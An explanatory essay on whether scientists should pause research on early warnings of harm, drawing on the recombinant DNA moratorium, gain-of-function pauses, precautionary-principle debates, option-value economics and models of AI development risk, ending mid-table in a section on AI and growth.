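# Whether Scientists Should Pause Risky Research When the Consequences Are Uncertain

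## What it means to pause research on an early warning

In July 1974, Paul Berg, David Baltimore, Herbert Boyer and eight other scientists published a letter in the journal *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. Nobody had shown that these experiments were dangerous, and they conceded that their worry rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

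Scientists have since faced the same choice in influenza virus research, human embryo editing and, most actively now, artificial intelligence development. They must decide what to do between the first suspicion that their work could cause great harm and the point at which someone can prove it or rule it out. People have given three main answers, and they disagree partly because they use the same few words in different senses.

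### Warnings and pauses

An early warning is a reasoned claim that research may cause serious harm, made before the harm has occurred or been demonstrated. It has to explain how the harm could happen, so general unease about new science doesn't count. Berg and colleagues, for example, warned that a new piece of DNA might spread among people or animals with unpredictable effects, because laboratories copy recombinant DNA inside the bacterium *E. coli*, strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, and bacteria exchange genes with one another.

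A current example is "mirror life", a hypothetical kind of organism built from mirror images of natural molecules. Such organisms might evade normal immune responses. According to Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala belonged to a group that called for a moratorium on mirror life.

A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary stop to a defined class of research. Scientists can adopt one voluntarily, funders can impose one as a condition of funding, and legislators can require one by law. A pause is unilateral if one laboratory, company or country stops while others remain free to continue, and coordinated if all the main competitors stop together.

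In 1971 Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus known to cause cancer in hamsters, into *E. coli*. A young virologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object. According to the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025), Berg found the objection outrageous, but after talking it over with friends and colleagues he halted the experiments that December, although he had "no hard data" that they were dangerous. This pause was unilateral. In the 1974 letter, he joined a request for a coordinated one. Governments also use moratoria in military affairs. Cleobury (2024), in *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?*, defines a moratorium as a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities.

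### Risk and uncertainty

In everyday speech, a risk is any harm that might happen. Decision theorists use the word more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), people decide "under risk" when they know the relevant probabilities and "under uncertainty" when they know only some of them or none. An engineer with long records of how often a component fails is close to deciding under risk, while an expert who has to guess the failure rate of a new type of component is deciding under uncertainty. Strictly speaking, only fair dice and similar textbook devices have fully known probabilities, so treating a real decision as one under risk is a simplification, though often a useful one.

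A further condition is ignorance, in which some possible outcomes have not occurred to anyone. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001), which draws on histories of hazards that regulators mostly tackled late, gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons. Nobody realized that an ozone hole was possible until scientists proposed a mechanism for ozone depletion in 1974.

An early warning turns ignorance about a danger into uncertainty. Someone has identified a possible outcome, but there are usually too few past cases to estimate how often it occurs. The biologists were in roughly this position in 1974, and it helps explain why two well-informed people can disagree about a warning for years without either having miscalculated.

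Ordinary scientific standards of proof don't settle whether an early warning justifies a pause, because scientists designed them for a different purpose. Scientists generally consider a false positive (announcing an effect that isn't there) worse than a false negative (missing one that is). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of toxicologists who get inconclusive results when they test a new substance. Their suspicion that it is toxic has a scientific basis, but a textbook couldn't state it without reservation, so a regulator who relies only on established science will never act on it.

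Anyone who acts on an early warning has to choose how many false alarms to accept for each real danger caught. The choice is easy when an aircraft engine may have a serious defect, and the flight is delayed. It is harder with a research programme, because the delay may itself lead to deaths if the work would have produced a treatment. The European Environment Agency distinguishes several levels of proof, including "scientifically based suspicion", "reasonable grounds for concern" and "beyond reasonable doubt", and points out that each places burdens and benefits on different groups. Much of the argument over pauses is about which level should be enough to justify one.

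### Accident and misuse

Research can cause harm by accident or by misuse, when someone uses the results for harmful ends. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) also distinguishes unintended from deliberate misuse.

In 1971 Berg feared an accident. Two years earlier, Jonathan Beckwith and James Shapiro at Harvard had feared that other people might later misuse their work. They had isolated a single gene from a living bacterium, and they called a press conference to denounce their own achievement, citing eugenics among other things. In the Science History Institute's account, the zoologist Matthew Cobb says their experiment itself was not going to do any harm.

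Accidents and deliberate misuse need different remedies. Containment, meaning physical and biological barriers that keep an experimental organism inside the laboratory, can do a lot to protect against accidents, but it doesn't stop someone from misusing a method they read about in a journal.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, think these two categories leave out the pressures under which people work. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. The crash could be classed as an accident, but a more careful engineer in the same job would have faced the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many such situations,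 a change in one party's behaviour barely changes the risk.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British technology scholar David Collingridge described the problem of timing in 1980. Genus and Stirling quote his formulation in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Early in a technology's life, people can control it, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

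Control gets harder partly because a technology becomes entrenched, as other investments and habits grow up around it. Genus and Stirling draw out three further obstacles from Collingridge's work:

- Competition between firms or countries narrows the options, until everyone is trying to perfect the same design and nobody explores alternatives.
- Experts and organisations with a stake in the technology shield it from criticism.
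- Projects with long lead times, large units and specialised infrastructure cost a great deal to reverse. Collingridge's cases included nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle.

A pause can be seen as an attempt to stay in the early, controllable stage a little longer while people learn more. This works only if they can get the missing knowledge without doing the work they have stopped, and sometimes they can't. Before car makers introduced air bags on a large scale around 1990, engineers ran crash tests with dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the bags still caused a considerable number of injuries, mostly minor, and that engineers reduced these by studying real accidents. More years of laboratory tests might well have missed the same problems. But learning from real accidents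 is tolerable only where the first failures are small and people can correct them, and the warnings at issue here are mostly about harms that might be large and impossible to correct.

Collingridge wanted people to keep several technical options open, prefer choices with low fixed costs, and avoid decisions that can't be taken in small steps. He did not conclude that they should stop. Both sides of the argument over pauses can use his advice, because a pause keeps options open and a supervised research programme that starts with the mildest experiments proceeds in small steps.

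### What a pause has to specify

A proposal to pause research must say more than "stop this research" to be workable. *Germline genome editing*, an article on whether an international moratorium on heritable changes to human DNA would work, sets out what a moratorium must state. So does SRM360, which provides information on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. Together, these sources and the pauses that scientists and governments have tried give five requirements.

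1. Which work stops. In 1974 Berg and colleagues named two types of experiment and asked only for careful thought about another. When biologists proposed limits on editing the human germline (sperm, eggs and embryos) in 2015, they discouraged clinical use and encouraged laboratory research, as *Trust in Science* recounts.

2. Whom the pause binds. The 1974 letter was addressed to scientists throughout the world, who could ignore it. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for one part of gain-of-function research, a term that here covers any research expected to make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat. The pause applied to projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies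 for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the pause covered every government agency, so that none could fund what another had to refuse. Agency heads could still grant a waiver for work "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". A rule of this kind has force, but only over people who want the government's money.

3. How long it lasts. *Germline genome editing* allows two forms, a fixed term that the parties can extend by agreement, or a stop that runs until a stated event. An open-ended moratorium is on this view a contradiction in terms.

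4. What people are to learn in the meantime. The 1974 letter included a request for experiments to evaluate the hazards. Without a plan like that, a pause may end with everyone as uncertain as before. The European Environment Agency describes how the British government kept citing a lack of evidence about mad cow disease while nobody was looking for any. Vets identified the disease in 1986, but research to check that cows did not pass it to their calves began only in 1989, and it eventually showed that they did.

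5. What ends it. The American pause of 2014 was to run until the government had completed a deliberation and adopted a new policy. The 1974 pause was to run until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The American condition was easier to verify, since anyone can see whether a government has adopted a policy. The 1974 condition was closer to the actual worry, but someone had to judge when scientists had met it, and whether the pause should end was a particular concern at the international meeting that followed, according to its summary statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975).

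These details also distinguish a pause from measures that people confuse with it, such as a ban. A ban has no planned end, and its supporters think the activity is morally wrong or the danger unacceptable. A moratorium, in SRM360's account, gives people time to learn about the risks or negotiate a bargain. The two can be hard to tell apart, because a moratorium is sometimes the result of an attempted ban that only partly succeeded.

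A publication limit lets the experiment go ahead but restricts who may read the results. It is aimed at misuse and comes too late to prevent a laboratory accident. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* (2013) criticises the handling of two experiments on bird flu viruses because, as far as the public could tell, nobody asked whether the work should be done at all until publication was in dispute.

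A safety condition also lets the work go ahead, provided that the scientists take stated precautions. A pause can turn into a safety condition. This was always possible in 1974, because the letter listed better methods of preventing spread as one of two ways the pause could end.

### Three positions and four disputed questions

The first position is that when a warning is credible and the possible harm is grave, scientists should pause the research until they know more. It draws on the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of proof that something is harmful is no reason to delay protecting against it.

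The second option is to continue, either with safeguards suited to the danger or under existing rules. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2018) complain in *Moratoria and Innovation in the Reproductive Sciences* that policymakers have often responded to new bioscience with a hasty ban or pause instead of dialogue or time-limited oversight.

The third position is to pause only if others do too. People who hold it may take the warning entirely seriously, but they expect a party that stops alone to lose out without reducing the danger much.

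These positions differ on four questions, all at least partly factual. One is how reliable early warnings are. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013) reviews 34 case studies, finds precautionary action in only five, and describes delays of decades between warning and response in many of the others. Most of the cases involve hazards that are now well established, so they are better evidence of the harm that can follow when a warning is neglected than of how often warnings prove right. The same project also examined 88 warnings that had been called false alarms.

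Another question is whether anyone can estimate the danger. If experts can defend a rough probability of disaster, they can weigh it against the value of the research. If their estimates differ too much to be useful, the dispute shifts to who should bear the burden of proof.

It is also unclear how widely scientists would comply with a pause. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that many scientists protested against the 1974 letter but that all of them observed it. Their compliance is encouraging, but the field was tiny. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told Michigan Public that the field's small size made it possible to keep things more or less under control, and that the tools are now cheap and widespread.

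Finally, rivals may overtake those who pause. In 1972, the year after Berg halted his experiments, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer took up a much simpler technique for the same kind of work. The Science History Institute quotes Berg as saying that "now anybody can do anything". Cohen wanted to understand antibiotic resistance and was not racing Berg. But in a capability race, where each party fears what will happen if a rival develops the technology first, whoever stops may also lose the lead, and perhaps any influence over how carefully the others proceed.

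## The case for pausing while the danger is unknown

People who favour pausing first usually concede that the danger may not exist, as Berg and his co-signatories did in 1974. They argue that a pause loses some time if the research turns out to be safe, but going ahead may cause irreversible harm if it turns out to be dangerous. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have developed this asymmetry into different arguments, some much stronger than others.

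### Jonas and the bad prognosis

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when forecasts about a powerful technology conflict, people should give more weight to the pessimistic one. He called this a "heuristic of fear" and thought fear was informative because people often find out what they value only when they see it under threat.

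Jonas argued for caution partly because evolution proceeds by small changes and has time to correct its mistakes, while technology makes large changes quickly, and each step makes the next one harder to refuse. He also thought that people may gamble with what is theirs, but nobody has the right to stake the existence of humanity. He allowed very large risks to escape a great evil, but not to pursue a great good. He therefore gave a forecast of human extinction more weight than a forecast of a better life, since people can live without the improvement.

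One difficulty is that always discounting reassuring evidence distorts a person's picture of the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports this criticism and the fear that the distortion would eventually do more harm than good. It also reports the reply that regulators, whose standard of proof differs from that of scientists, can act on the worse forecast without believing it. Scientists deciding whether to pause their own work have to use the scientific standard when they judge the evidence and the regulatory one when they decide how to act on it.

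### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle turned concerns like these into rules for governments. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, states agreed that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The declaration requires little beyond that. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, goes further by calling for precautions against any threat to health or the environment and putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

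The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses many such formulas. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, borrows a classification from Richard Stewart, who separates four versions:

- Nonpreclusion: uncertainty about a substantial harm should not prevent regulation.
- Margin of safety: regulators should hold an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted adverse effects.
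- Best available technology: people whose activity might cause substantial harm must use the best protective technology, unless they can show that there is no appreciable risk.
- Prohibitory: regulators should forbid such an activity, unless its supporters can show that there is no appreciable risk.

Under the nonpreclusion version, a government may pause experiments that it can't prove dangerous, but it doesn't have to. Under the prohibitory version, it must stop those experiments until scientists show that they are safe, which may be impossible without doing some of them. The 1974 letter fell between the two, since its signatories asked for a stop without proof of harm but would have accepted better containment in place of proof of safety.

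Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle as truisms, useful mainly against people who demand unambiguous evidence before they will spend anything on protection. He suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence might lead to further research, stronger evidence to public disclosure, and still stronger evidence to legal controls. This works well for a chemical already on the market but less well for an early warning about research, because the further research may be what the warning is about.

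### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein criticizes the strong precautionary principle, which calls for strict regulation whenever a risk is scientifically plausible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that it "leads in no direction at all" because every option, including inaction, carries some risk.

Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but delays their access to good ones. A ban on genetically modified food might prevent ecological damage, but it might also keep people from getting cheaper, more nutritious crops that would have saved lives. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. In each case someone can point to a serious but unproven harm from acting and from not acting, so a regulator who applied the strong principle consistently would have to forbid both.

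Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they see only some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, assume nature is benign, and notice dangers that come easily to mind. They also dwell on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. A pause in medical research can look free of risk for the same reasons, since it is easier to picture the victims of a laboratory accident than the patients who would have benefited from a treatment nobody has developed yet.

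This is a convincing objection to any rule that counts every possible harm. The natural reply is to count fewer harms, as Sunstein himself later did. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes two narrower principles. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. When an outcome could be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) adds that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians tend to delay when the costs come now and the benefits come much later.

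The narrower principles are still open to dispute. Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time only runs one way. A patient's death while waiting for a treatment is as permanent as a death in an accident. And if both the research and the pause could plausibly end in catastrophe, a rule against catastrophe again rules out both. Narrowing the principle therefore works best where only one of the two carries a credible risk of catastrophe.

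### When to prepare for the worst

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to specify when people should base a decision on the worst case. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

As a general rule maximin is too timid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that yields either 7 or 6 and another that yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, accepts the rule only under four conditions:

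1. People can't know the probabilities of the outcomes, or can estimate them only very insecurely.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they would reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner thinks buying insurance fits this pattern. A household gives up a modest sum that it can spare to avoid a ruinous loss.

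Early warnings about research often meet the condition about probabilities, and sometimes the one about unacceptable outcomes. The requirement that threats be realistic excludes far-fetched disasters, which answers part of Sunstein's objection. The condition about gains is usually the hardest to meet. A biologist motivated by curiosity can perhaps wait a few years for the result, but someone with a fatal disease cares a great deal about gains above the present minimum.

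Even people who agree to be cautious can disagree about what caution requires. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which the encyclopedia retells, a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail, and would in any case harm animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the death of the lake at -12 and the harm to the animals at -5. People following maximin would leave the lake alone, because the worst result of treating it is -17 and the worst result of doing nothing is -12. People following another rule, minimax regret, would treat it. They would compare each choice with the best choice in hindsight, and treating the lake can turn out at most 5 points worse than that, while doing nothing can turn out 7 points worse. Research that might itself prevent a disaster poses the same problem.

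*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that several precautionary practices, taken from navigation, match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's single principle does. That may be right, but his conditions still help test when worst-case reasoning is plausible.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two possible grounds for worst-case reasoning. Some people are averse to ambiguity, so when they can't assign precise probabilities, they decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Others would give extra weight to bad outcomes even if they knew the exact odds. An early warning appeals to both groups, but better probability estimates would reassure only the first.

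Uncertainty about the danger of research is not in itself a reason to continue it. In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, Gardiner (2004) points out that unknown climate feedbacks could make warming either milder or much worse than expected. Likewise, a laboratory that can't reliably estimate the danger of an experiment may be overestimating or underestimating it.

### The option value of waiting

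Economists have made a case for delay that doesn't depend on pessimism. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows what it will be worth if left alone. People can still develop a preserved area once they know more, but they can't restore a developed one if they regret the decision. Only preservation lets them use what they learn, which gives it an extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

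Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. The OECD, which credits both, calls this extra value "quasi-option value" and lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If any of them is missing, waiting gains nothing. The argument holds even for someone who is indifferent to risk and cares only about the average result.

Suppose a research project would bring a benefit of 100 but has a 2% chance of also causing a loss of 3,000. Delaying it by a year would mean a loss of 10. The expected loss from the research is 2% of 3,000, or 60. Going ahead now is therefore worth 100 - 60 = 40, so on an ordinary calculation the scientists should start.

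Now suppose that a year of study would always reveal the danger if it is real. In 98 cases out of 100, the study finds nothing, and the scientists go ahead and gain the benefit of 100. In the other two, they abandon the project and get nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 98 - 10 = 88, more than twice as much as going ahead.

A year of study will rarely be that informative. Let *d* be the probability that it reveals the danger, if there is one. The scientists will then sometimes miss a real danger and go ahead, with a net result of 100 - 3,000 = -2,900. This happens with probability 0.02 × (1 - *d*). The value of waiting becomes

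98 - 58(1 - *d*) - 10 = 30 + 58*d*.

This exceeds 40 only when *d* is greater than 10/58, or about 0.17.

| Chance that the year reveals a real danger | Value of waiting | Value of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.17 | about 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 59 | 40 |
| 1 | 88 | 40 |

If researchers learn nothing during a pause, the outcome is worse than going ahead by exactly the harm the delay causes. But a pause to study the risk is worthwhile even if the study has only about a one-in-six chance of catching the danger, because the potential loss is so much larger than the harm from waiting.

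The example depends on several assumptions, and some of them make a big difference:

- Someone can estimate the probability. If experts can say only that it lies between 0.5% and 5%, going ahead is worth anything from 85 to -50. At 5%, abandoning the project is better than starting it now, and a pause is better than abandoning it only if *d* is above about 0.41.
- Safeguards can't reduce the loss. If containment cut it from 3,000 to 300, going ahead would be worth 94, and even a perfectly informative pause would be worth only 88.
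- The study never condemns safe research. If it did so one time in ten, waiting would be worth 9.8 less and *d* would have to exceed about 0.34, so the record of false alarms matters.
- Nobody else does the research in the meantime. A rival who carries on changes the sums.
- Only the average result counts. Someone who gives extra weight to disasters would accept a less informative pause.
- The scientists can learn about the danger without doing the research.

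The last assumption is often the most doubtful. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also made it. In their model, information arrives with time, whatever people decide about development. This assumption is reasonable for a forest, which biologists can study while it stands, but less reasonable for many experiments.

### Adopting a dangerous technology gradually

There are options between a pause and an immediate start. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that promises faster growth but might have disastrous uses. In their model, each sector can keep the old technology or switch to the new one. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back.

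Their result depends on three features. First, society learns over time, because each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. Second, adoption may be irreversible. Third, the damage grows with the technology's capability, because a more powerful tool is more harmful in the wrong hands. Under these conditions, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the least dangerous sectors. Adoption usually speeds up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

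In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the new technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

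If a new technology could do great damage, the faster growth it brings is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Faster growth makes a possible disaster larger, and it makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. When the damage in a sector is smaller than what the technology produces there, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

Firms should also not be left to set the pace in this model, because a firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

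They acknowledge that nobody knows the right values for the main parameters and that the model ignores aversion to risk. If regulation can prevent misuse, faster adoption may be best. The model also assumes that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, though in reality early use might reveal dangers sooner, or create them. The result doesn't directly support a pause on research, because in the model the new technology keeps improving whether or not anyone uses it. It supports restraint in using a technology while its development continues.

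In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people learn about a technology by scaling it up as well as by waiting, but can't scale it back down. Under the "adaptive speed limit" they recommend, a regulator caps how far a developer may scale up in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. A pause is the special case in which the cap doesn't rise for a while.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap gives society the best worst-case guarantee, even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer is learning or how much of the harm the developer ignores. Roughly, a developer who gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, is always keener than society to push ahead. So if the developer chooses to stay below the cap, society has at least as much reason to prefer that. The proof doesn't show where the cap should be, and they leave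 open who should set it and how to enforce it.

They apply the idea to the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments. In hindsight, they consider the call premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. The absence of harm is weak evidence that going ahead was right, since in the worked example going ahead turns out well 98 times in 100 even when waiting would have been much better. The knowledge gained from scaling is a stronger argument, because during a pause in 2023 people could have learned only what can be found out without building the more powerful systems.

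## The case for continuing, with or without safeguards

If scientists can find out how dangerous something is only by working on it, a pause keeps them from finding out. Some people conclude that research should continue under precautions matched to the danger. Others think most early warnings don't justify even a temporary stop.

### Safeguards graded to the danger

Under graded safeguards, scientists estimate how dangerous each experiment is and take stricter precautions with the more dangerous ones. They start with the safest experiments and tighten or relax the rules as they learn, as biologists did with the containment levels they adopted in 1975.

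American food regulators did something similar with nitrites, which producers use to cure bacon and ham. Nitrites can form cancer-causing nitrosamines in the body, but they also prevent botulism, and nobody had found a single substitute that did everything they do. As Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), the US Department of Agriculture chose not to ban them. In 1978 it required producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical to block the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of nitrosamines.

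The regulators had an advantage because chemists could already measure the nitrosamines. Scientists warned early about research often have nothing comparable to measure until the work is under way. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that this is true of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that safety researchers can study only weaker precursors until such a system exists, but can then run it in confined conditions and see how it fails. He assumes that safety research would progress very fast for some weeks or months after that, then more slowly, though nobody has been able to check this.

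In one of Bostrom's models, researchers test the system repeatedly, and the chance of failing each test equals the system's actual chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20% chance of catastrophe would therefore pass four tests out of five. Such tests expose very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even so, developers do better if they use the results to decide when to launch than if they fix a date in advance. Bostrom adds that this depends on whether they are willing to act on bad results.

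For the research project with a 2% chance of causing a loss of 3,000, going ahead with safeguards is better than a year of perfectly informative study only if the safeguards keep the loss below 600, a cut of four-fifths. If the study would reveal only half of real dangers, keeping the loss below 1,100 is enough. Safeguards are therefore most attractive when people know how the harm would happen and a pause would teach them little.

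The weakness of this position is that someone has to estimate the danger before choosing safeguards to match it. Scientists who can't say whether a risk is 0.5% or 5% will struggle to say which precautions it needs. If they guess too low, they may discover their mistake through an accident.

### The case against stopping at all

People who would continue under existing rules point out that issuing a warning takes little effort, while the burden of heeding it falls on others. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link, and in 2004 ten of the authors withdrew their support for the finding. Health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout, but Hansen and Tickner report that fewer British parents had their children vaccinated.

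Delaying research can also lead to deaths. Virologists who defend gain-of-function research claim that it helps people prepare for pandemics. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If a technology could prevent just 1% of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean about 620,000 more deaths. This argument holds only if the technology works and doesn't cause a disaster itself.

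A pause may not make people safe while it lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of AI development, separates the danger of moving to more capable systems from the danger of existing systems. A pause stops only the first. A month's delay is worthwhile if what people learn during it reduces the danger of later development by more than the danger existing systems pose that month.

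The remaining worry is that a temporary stop will become permanent. Bostrom suggests two ways this could happen. People may put off a frightening step as a swimmer puts off getting into cold water, and repeat the same reasoning each time the new date comes. Or the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, after which a new group with the same preference has replaced them.

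Food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill bacteria and pests, gives this worry some support. According to Hansen and Tickner, American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after animal studies found adverse effects, and approved no new uses until the early 1980s. But they resumed approvals once international reviewers had judged the food safe. The halt in ordering American nuclear plants after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 is a weaker example than it looks. Utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants by late 1975, and rising costs and slow growth in demand were a major reason.

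### How often warnings are wrong

The European Environment Agency published two collections of case histories. The first, in 2001, covered hazards from 1896 to 2000. The second added 20 case studies, including leaded petrol and mercury poisoning (IISD, 2013). In *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the agency says its purpose was to ask whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm.

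Every case in the 2001 volume was a warning that people failed to act on. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a handful of works.

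They counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or above on the scale they used), that the activity did not pose that risk. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies where these existed, then national reviews, then journal articles.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
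|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Vaccines and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Of the other three false alarms, only food irradiation resembles a pause. The remaining two were a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned and the American swine flu programme of 1976.

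In the swine flu case, officials acted quickly as a precaution. Twelve soldiers had fallen ill with a new strain and one had died, so the government set out to vaccinate the whole population. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but officials thought distribution would then take too long. About 40 million people got the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among everyone else.

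Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their figures don't support so strong a claim. They found four false alarms among 88 cases, or less than 5%, but the 88 include 32 cases in which nobody yet knew whether the risk was real. Among the cases they classed as either real or false, one in eight was false. An estimate for all warnings, whether or not regulators acted on them, would also need to consider the 11 that regulators ignored. If all 11 were false, the proportion would be 15 out of 43, or about a third.

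Cox (2007) makes a more damaging criticism in *Regulatory False Positives*, arguing that the reviewers labelled many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating assumptions about how much contaminated soil children eat as evidence that dioxin was harming them. With such criteria, they could have classed a nonexistent risk as real and so missed some false alarms. Their category of real risks is certainly broad, since it includes both the flavouring monosodium glutamate and second-hand smoke. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

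The review is still evidence against the critics of precaution, because their own examples should include an unusually high share of false alarms. But it doesn't give an error rate for early warnings in general. Most of the 88 cases also concern products or pollution that people were already exposed to, and a warning about an experiment nobody has done may well be less reliable.

### Judging warnings in hindsight

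Nobody has a complete list of early warnings from which to calculate an error rate. People remember the warnings that came true and forget most of those that came to nothing, which makes warnings look more reliable than they are.

It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and dismiss a valid warning, because a warning that people heed can look false when the harm doesn't happen. Critics called the alarm about nitrites one of the great unfounded health scares. But producers had responded by changing their methods, and the nitrite left in cured meat fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. If few people then got cancer from bacon, that could mean the danger was never serious or that the precautions worked.

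Researchers can sometimes tell whether a precaution was needed by studying how the harm would occur. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, but through a mechanism that appears irrelevant in humans. Regulators couldn't have known this when they required a warning label in 1977, so their decision was reasonable even though the danger wasn't real. Researchers can also compare places that took precautions with places that didn't, but a worldwide pause on research would rule out that comparison.

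### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Even a sound warning might not justify stopping research that is valuable enough. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of human extinction people should accept in return for the economic growth AI might bring. In the simple model in his working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the 1% figure.

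He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The first year of AI therefore has an expected loss of 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, and a gain of 10%, so it is worth having. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption. Once it is worth ten years' consumption, the expected loss equals the 10% gain, and they should stop using AI.

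How long this takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent by a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2 or more, well-being can't rise above a ceiling, however much people consume.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
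| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
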